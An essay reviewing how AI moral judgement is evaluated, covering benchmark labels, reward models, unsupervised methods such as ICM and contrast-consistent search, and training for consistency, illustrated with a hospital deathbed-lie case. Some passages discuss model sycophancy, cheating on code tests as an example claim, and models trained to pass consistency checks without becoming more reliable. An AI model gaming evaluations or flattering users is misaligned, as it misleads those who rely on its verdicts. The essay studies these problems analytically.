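Discarding the items on which annotators disagree gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the questions on which people most need advice. Suppose annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 600. A model matches 95% of the agreed labels but would do no better than a coin toss on the other 400 items. Even if every agreed label is true, the model would answer only 77% of the original 1,000 correctly.

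Some labels may also be false. Reviewers who relabelled a sample of ETHICS disagreed with the workers on 19% of the utilitarian items, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations. If the reviewers were right, a model that always answered correctly would score 81%. A model that scored 90% would have matched some of the false labels, and could be right on anywhere from 71% to 91% of the items.

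In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare a model that predicts people's moral judgements with a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics.

Taking a majority vote among annotators creates a further problem, because a group's combined judgements can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026, *Beyond Verdicts*). Suppose three annotators agree that the doctor must tell the dying woman the truth only if two claims hold: that she really wants it, and that patients who want the truth must be told.

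| | She really wants the truth | Patients who want the truth must be told | The doctor must tell her |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A model that matched all three majority labels would get full marks even though its answers were inconsistent. Keeping only unanimous items would avoid this, but would leave no items in this example.

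High scores on several benchmarks may also be less impressive than they look. Clausen and colleagues found that most of the 45 collections they examined can be traced to ETHICS and two others, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. All three relied mainly on Reddit and paid online workers. A hospital that tested a model on five of these collections could be testing it against much the same opinions each time.

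### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

In *A Category Mistake* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Travis LaCroix argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it isn't. Philosophers invent dilemmas to find out which features of a case affect our judgements and to challenge moral principles, not to test whether someone can give the correct answer.

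*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) extends the argument to ethics as a whole. A benchmark needs correct answers, and there is no agreed set of correct moral answers. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to someone, so a tester has to say whose they are. A test of whether a model follows a particular hospital's code of ethics, for example, can have an answer key. However, a perfect score would show only that the model follows the code, and the code might be wrong.

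The best answer to LaCroix and Luccioni is that a benchmark doesn't have to cover every moral question. Snoswell and colleagues agree that moral ground truth is generally out of reach, but make an exception for extreme cases. A test of extreme cases could expose a judge like Caligula, though passing it wouldn't show that a judge is good. For other cases, they propose asking whether a judge is reasonable. A reasonable judge gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Snoswell and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that it helps people cooperate, since people who disagree can still predict and work with someone who meets it.

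This is a good standard for deciding whom to work with, but it doesn't measure reliability. If two reasonable doctors give opposite verdicts on every disputed yes-or-no case, they are right half the time on average. Testers also have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and in 1800 many would have accepted verdicts in favour of slavery. LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly say that the acceptable range reflects the testers' values.

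### Moral performance and moral competence

A verdict can be right for the wrong reason. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), a Nature paper by Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations).

Suppose two models both say that the doctor must not lie to the dying woman, one because she asked a direct question and the other because the son's question contains the word "lie". Their performance is the same until the son asks instead whether the doctor may "reassure her that she'll recover". Only the first model will then give the same verdict. Competence would give the hospital a reason to expect that success on one set of cases will carry over to another. Haas and colleagues think that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable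 moral performance at scale.

They recommend new test questions, because the published ones are probably in models' training data, along with commentary on them. Testers should also vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short-answer form. They should also change both details that matter and details that don't. For example, lying to your spouse is usually acceptable if it keeps a surprise party secret, but the day of the week makes no difference. When people disagree about whether a detail matters, such as whether the doctor lies or just stays silent, testers face the same problem as in tests for bias.

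Few researchers have tested competence in this sense. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard. In 33 papers, the researchers asked the models for justifications, but none investigated whether the stated justification had produced the verdict. Nearly all the papers used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model.

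### Finding what matters in a messy case

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can do that work themselves. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of laypeople responded to 12 published cases by listing the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons, reaching a verdict and saying what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs, without being told who had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

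The second experiment used 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. A new group of 586 people compared the responses. The table shows the estimated chance that a rater would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the laypeople's. The percentages come from the study's scores, converted with the formula that turns a gap between two reward-model scores into a preference probability.

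| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task in the first experiment, but three did worse at identifying relevant features in the second. This supports the worry that tidy cases make models look better than they are. However, the differences are modest, and the two experiments also used different raters and different laypeople to write the responses. Most of the raters in the first lived in the United States or Canada, and most in the second lived in Britain. In both experiments, the researchers used each model's first response to a case but picked the best of several people's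 responses. Developers have since replaced all six models.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and raters didn't significantly prefer their responses to the laypeople's on any task. The philosophers may have been no better at moral reasoning, or they may have been better and the raters couldn't tell, as Cholbi's credentials problem would suggest. Because the raters were also laypeople, we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

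### Marking reasons with a rubric

The criteria in *MoReBench* came from 53 experts with a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, giving each a weight from −3 to +3, and another reviewed them. A language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

Suppose a shortened list for the deathbed lie gave +3 for noting that the woman had asked a direct question, +2 for considering her distress and −3 for advising the doctor to forge her test results. An answer that noted the question, ignored her distress and didn't suggest forgery would earn 3 points for the question and 3 for avoiding the forgery, or 6 of the 8 available points (75%).

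The researchers scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before answering. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about explaining how considerations fit together. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but the scores it lists for individual models average 47.9%.) Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why some small models outscored larger ones from the same company.

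To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that the criteria are roughly neutral, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias. However, if exactly one conclusion is true in each case, half of these arguments led to a false verdict, and they scored as well as the other half. A high score can therefore show that a judge argues well without showing that its verdicts are usually true.

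The scores also depend on whose standard of good argument the graders use. About 83% of the experts were from the United States, Britain or Canada, and nearly three-quarters were men. When two experts checked whether answers met the criteria, they mostly agreed, but this shows how consistently they applied the criteria, not whether they would have written the same ones. Schuster and Kilov note that medical ethicists disagree about general principles and entire ethical frameworks as well as particular cases. A utilitarian might well give less weight than a Kantian to the fact that the woman asked a direct question.

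A separate set of 150 scenarios partly avoids this problem by telling models which of five moral theories to apply, which is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend. The scenarios test how well a model can follow a theory, whether or not the theory is true. Models averaged 66% on Kant's theory and 65% on Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 57% on David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people.

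### Sounding like an expert

Other researchers use the public's ratings as the standard. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher than The Ethicist's on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. Snoswell and colleagues consider such direct comparisons promising because they assess the quality of the reasoning and not just whether people can spot the machine.

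Perceived expertise is different from actual expertise, even when people are rating correctness. Suppose 70% of raters think the deathbed lie is permissible, and each prefers the adviser who agrees with them. An adviser who permits the lie will beat one who forbids it by 70% to 30%, whether or not the lie is permissible. Hiding the advisers' identities prevents prejudice for or against machines, but it doesn't correct the raters' moral mistakes.

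Researchers could test how well such raters recognise correct advice in fields where the correct answers are known. For example, they could ask raters to choose between two medical answers, one correct and the other well written but wrong, and count the correct choices. If the raters usually chose the wrong answer, we would have a strong reason to distrust their ratings of moral advice. Usually choosing the correct one would be some evidence in favour of their moral ratings, but only if the ability to recognise good medical advice carries over to ethics.

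## Reward models and training for consistency

Developers usually train reward models on people's preferences between answers, so a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores can pick up those people's moral mistakes. Some researchers have instead had a model produce its own labels or judge its own arguments.

### From preferences to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r₁ and answer B has the score r₂, then

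probability that a rater prefers A = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the son, and 80 prefer the one that permits the lie. If the two scores start equal, the formula predicts an even split. Each choice of the permissive answer raises the gap between the scores, and each choice of the other answer lowers it, by the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice. When the gap reaches 1.39, the formula predicts that 80% will choose the permissive answer. The 80 raters who chose it then raise the gap by 0.2 each, and the other 20 lower it by 0.8 each. Both totals are 16, so the gap stays at 1.39.

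The scores also yield predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose a third answer tells the son to ask the ethicist, and 60% of raters rank it below the answer that forbids the lie. The gap between those two scores is 0.41, so the permissive answer is 1.79 ahead of the third one, and the formula predicts that 86% of raters would prefer the permissive answer to the third.

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't rank three answers to the same prompt in a circle, though a group of raters can. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer to the second, 60% the second to the third and 60% the third to the first, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The scores are coherent even though the raters' preferences aren't. That coherence comes from giving each answer one number, so it is no evidence that the scores are right.

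### What a reward model's "accuracy" measures

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. Its accuracy is the share in which it scores the answer people preferred higher. In the son's case, a reward model that scores the permissive answer higher matches 80% of the raters' choices, or 100% of the labels if the developers label by majority. If the lie is wrong, the permissive answer is mistaken whichever way accuracy is measured.

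*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines accuracy as agreement with a benchmark's "golden" labels. For Alpaca, a collection of user requests with two answers each, the golden label is the majority vote of four people. A model trained on one person's choice per pair matched these majorities only 65.5% of the time, probably in part because individual raters often disagree with the majority.

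### Rewording and inherited values

A reward model can also agree with raters for superficial reasons. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the text given to reward models in ways that should not have affected how they ranked the answers. The accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, including to other kinds of change. *reWordBench* adapted a general benchmark, so its results don't show how often rewording would reverse a ranking of moral advice.

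A reward model's values come partly from the language model it is built on, as well as from its raters. In *Reward model interpretability via optimal and pessimal tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked reward models value-laden questions and scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. Reward models with similar purposes ranked the tokens quite differently. A follow-up, *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* (2026), found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth and connection. The difference remained when both kinds were trained on the same preference data, so it must have come from the underlying language models. One-word answers are much simpler than a verdict on a deathbed lie, but a hospital still couldn't identify all the values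 in the scores by studying only the raters.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues tried to do without raters. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of claims as true or false using only a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as a chatbot. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions

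To measure mutual predictability, the program takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to that claim's label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α, which starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on the tests for a piece of code is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities in the table are made up.

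| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.80 | 0 | −45 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| All four | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The third set scores badly because a model that has seen honesty labelled harmless won't expect the same label for cheating. The second set is as free of contradictions as the first, and nearly as predictable. It loses only because the model has learned from human writing what "harmless" means. The last set contains two contradictory pairs, which the formula counts once in each direction. It wins all the same, since any label is easy to predict when all the labels are the same. ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly as it searches:

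1. The program gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another claim, which may be one it has already labelled. It favours unlabelled claims with a logical connection to labelled ones.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
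5. If the overall score has risen, it keeps the new set. If the score has fallen by x, it keeps the new set with probability e^(−x/T), and otherwise goes back to the old one.

The number T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. The program has a 61% chance of accepting a fall of 5 points at the first step, but only about a 1% chance at the 2,000th. Accepting some worse sets early helps the program escape a bad start. Developers can then train the model on the finished labels.

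On school maths problems, models trained on ICM's labels were right 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On Alpaca, they matched the majority vote 68.0% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on individual people's choices. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to build a reward model for a version of the chatbot Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting chatbot scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they measure what that model rewards.

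ICM failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They ranked poems that mentioned the sun as better, but didn't give the model this rule. ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favoured mentioning the sun. The method can only bring out a standard that the model has already learned.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) doubt that all of ICM is needed. They had a model label some claims, fed the labels back as examples for the next round, and enforced logical consistency. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of it, so much of the improvement may come from showing the model what the task looks like. They also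 had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they found that ICM's consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match, which could have inflated its score of 90.9%.

### ICM on moral questions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral claims in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They used four freely available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One set of 2,024 claims came from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers. A typical claim is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice.

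ICM's labels agreed with Norm Bank's at least 81% of the time for every model. They agreed more often than labels from the chatbot versions of the same models, and about as often as labels from models trained on the workers' own labels. On ETHICS, whose labels also come mostly from online workers, ICM raised one model's agreement on everyday morality from 67% to 96%. It did worst on the utilitarian items, where the largest model reached 82%. That score may be better than it looks, because a judge who agreed with the reviewers who rechecked a sample of those items would score only about 81%.

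Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for bias with 8,094 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay", which each pair one of 38 claims about human rights with one of 213 groups of people. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer 11.97% of the time on average, the chatbots 9.85% and ICM 4.1%.

Some of these errors may not be moral errors, because the statements describe the world as it is. A model is supposed to deny that refugees "are held in slavery or servitude", but some are, so a well-informed model could be marked wrong. All the models did better when the statements said what people *should* have, which fits this explanation. ICM also favours labels that predict one another, so it probably pushes a model towards giving the same answer for all 213 groups. This helps if the model would otherwise deny a right to one group and grant it to the rest, but not if it is wrong about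 every group.

In a further experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues trained a reward model on moral judgements without human labels. They used ICM to label 4,000 of about 199,000 claims and trained a first reward model on those labels. That model labelled the remaining claims, and they trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model agreed with Norm Bank on 71.3% to 75.4% of new claims, close to the rate for a reward model trained on the workers' labels.

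### Moral truth or the crowd's opinion?

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities. Their figures support only the narrower claim that the models can work out what online workers would say without seeing the workers' labels. They note that Norm Bank records its participants' views and is not a standard of right and wrong. When ICM and the workers disagree, nobody can tell from the score which is mistaken.

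Much of the agreement could come from the models' training text. Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS, some of which came from Reddit, as does much of the text that models are trained on. A model that has learned how people on the internet talk about quitting a job without notice will easily predict some of their verdicts from others. If ICM had started from a model trained only on what respectable people wrote in South Carolina in 1800, it would presumably have returned a set of judgements that reflected their views on slavery and contained very few contradictions.

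A defender of ICM can cite an experiment in which it did better than people. Wen and colleagues gave it pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. People got about 60% right and ICM about 80%, which matched training on the correct answers. Those answers came from the bloggers, so ICM wasn't just reproducing annotators' opinions. Perhaps a model that has read moral arguments from many places and periods could likewise make better moral judgements than online workers.

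The comparison depends on how moral truth could get into the text. A blogger's gender affects what they write about and which words they choose, whether or not any reader notices. Moral truth would have to leave similar traces, separate from people's opinions about it. David Brink could accept this, since he thinks injustice itself helps cause protests, and people write about protests. A robust realist who denies that moral facts have causal powers can't explain the traces this way. If the text carries only opinions, ICM can at best average out the quirks of individual writers, which would remove noise from the labels but leave any bias the writers share.

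*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical defence of ICM and similar methods. It argues that preferring coherent answers keeps a model from fitting its few labelled examples too closely, and that a pretrained model is the best available guide to coherence because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This is a good reason to expect answers that fit the data, but for moral questions the data are mostly what people have written about right and wrong.

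### Why falsehoods can pass a consistency test

An earlier method looked for truth inside the model instead of in its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which starts from the idea that truth has a structure few other features of a model share. If "cats are mammals" is true, its denial is false. The method feeds the model a question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and reads off the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. It then trains a probe, a small formula that turns these numbers into a probability of truth. If the probe gives p to the "yes" version and q to the "no" version, training tries to minimise

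(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can score perfectly by tracking any feature that a question either has or lacks, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could give p = 1 and q = 0 when the question mentions a doctor, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it doesn't. Both parts of the formula are then zero for every question, which is a perfect score. The same construction works for "the Pope would say yes" or "a utilitarian would say yes".

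The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training would find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments in which a model read film reviews and the probe was supposed to detect whether each review was positive. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of the prompts, the probes often learned to tell bananas from sheds. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted what Alice thought and did little better than chance on the reviews. (They may only have been checking whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

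The example of Alice is more worrying than the one with bananas, because a similar problem could arise with real moral questions. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so a search for consistency could find the morality of whichever group's beliefs the model represents most prominently.

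Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability partly to answer this criticism. It rules out bananas and sheds, because a random word on one prompt doesn't help to predict the word on the next. It seems much less effective against Alice. Someone who has read twenty of a strict Kantian's verdicts can predict the next one rather well, whether or not Kant was right.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested newer methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. In one test, the methods had to judge whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, but nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Another test mixed solutions to school maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done, and measured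 how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the maths. A share of 50% would mean that a method was as confident about the political claims as about the maths, and no method reached 60%.

Canavan and colleagues treat the political claims as having no well-defined answer. A moral realist would dispute that, but should still want a judge to be less sure about disputed political claims than about school arithmetic. A hospital that used such a method on the deathbed lie might get a confident verdict with no sign that the question was hard.

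### Rewarding good arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. They expected that learning to argue better would improve the model's judgement.

A large model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked whether the character in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 passed. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued each of these dilemmas from five perspectives, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers each time.

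The same model also served as the judge. It compared all 28 pairs among the eight answers, in both orders, and chose the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They turned the results into scores with a variant of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties:

probability that A beats B = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + ν e^r₂)

If ν is 1, this is the original formula and there are no ties. If ν is 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. Training then made the model more likely to write high-scoring answers, but penalized answers longer than the other seven.

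The model judged arguments reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it left a third undecided and agreed with people on 78.5% of the rest. The training also clearly changed its writing, making "must" and "should" more common and "because" and "though" rarer.

The table shows how the model did on moral questions that weren't part of its training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
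|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with both parties when each tells their story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Gives indirect advice, by its own marking | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing, by its own marking | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing, by a larger model's marking | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

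After training, the model was less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options were reordered. If each of those cases has one right answer, the error bound implies that at least 7% of its verdicts were false before training and at least 3% after. These figures are only minimums, and there is no evidence from the other measures that the true error rate fell. Sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking, hardly changed. The model also became more willing to accept the user's premises. If the son asks how the doctor should word the reassurance, he has assumed that reassuring her is permissible, and the trained model would be somewhat more likely to accept that assumption.

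The researchers never rewarded the model for ignoring the order of options in a moral question, so its extra consistency there was a side effect. In its other role, comparing the human arguments, the model became less consistent. Its choice changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9%.

Putting examples in the original model's prompt made its verdicts consistent without any training. With four well-chosen examples, order changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But by its own marking, the model now accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. Arbitrary examples also made it more consistent, with order changing 4.3% of verdicts, and it then accepted the framing in 81.4% of cases.

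The fall in accuracy on the fables is the weakest evidence that moral judgement got worse. Choosing one of five morals for each fable tests reading as well as moral judgement. The model also started reasoning more briefly before answering during training. When a second version of the experiment applied the training to the reasoning too, the model recovered about two of the three lost points.

The study used one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. In a larger model, better arguments might lead to better judgement. For the framing measure, the two markers disagreed widely about how often the model accepted a user's premises, although both found an increase. The results show that order-consistency can improve a great deal without the other measures improving, but they don't show that this usually happens.

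### How training on a test weakens it

Bayes's rule explains why such a result matters to anyone who uses consistency as a test. The rule gives the probability that a judge is reliable, once we know that the judge has passed:

probability = (share reliable × their pass rate) / (share of all judges who pass)

Suppose half of 100 judges are reliable. A consistency test passes 90% of the reliable judges and 60% of the unreliable ones, so 45 reliable and 30 unreliable judges pass. A judge who passes is then 60% likely to be reliable (45 of 75), up from 50%.

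Now suppose developers train the unreliable judges until 90% of them pass too, without making them any more reliable. Then 45 of each kind pass, so a judge who passes is 50% likely to be reliable. A judge who fails is also 50% likely to be reliable, up from 20% before the training, so the hospital learns nothing from either result.

Training for consistency might also make some judges better. Suppose it makes 10 of the 50 unreliable judges reliable and only teaches the other 40 to pass. Then 60 of the 100 judges are reliable, and so are 54 of the 90 who pass, which is 60% in both cases. The hospital can now have more confidence in any judge that went through the training, but learning that a particular judge passed still gives it no further reason for confidence. It would also need other evidence that the ten had improved, because they would have passed at the same rate if they hadn't.

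New test cases help when a model has memorised the published ones, but they don't solve this problem, because a model that has learned to ignore the order of the options will ignore it in new cases too. The hospital needs a different kind of test from the ones the developer trained for. A model trained to give the same verdict in either order could still fail when the son and his mother each tell their side of the story, as the DeepMind model often did. If developers train for that test too, the hospital will have to ask them what else changed when the scores improved.
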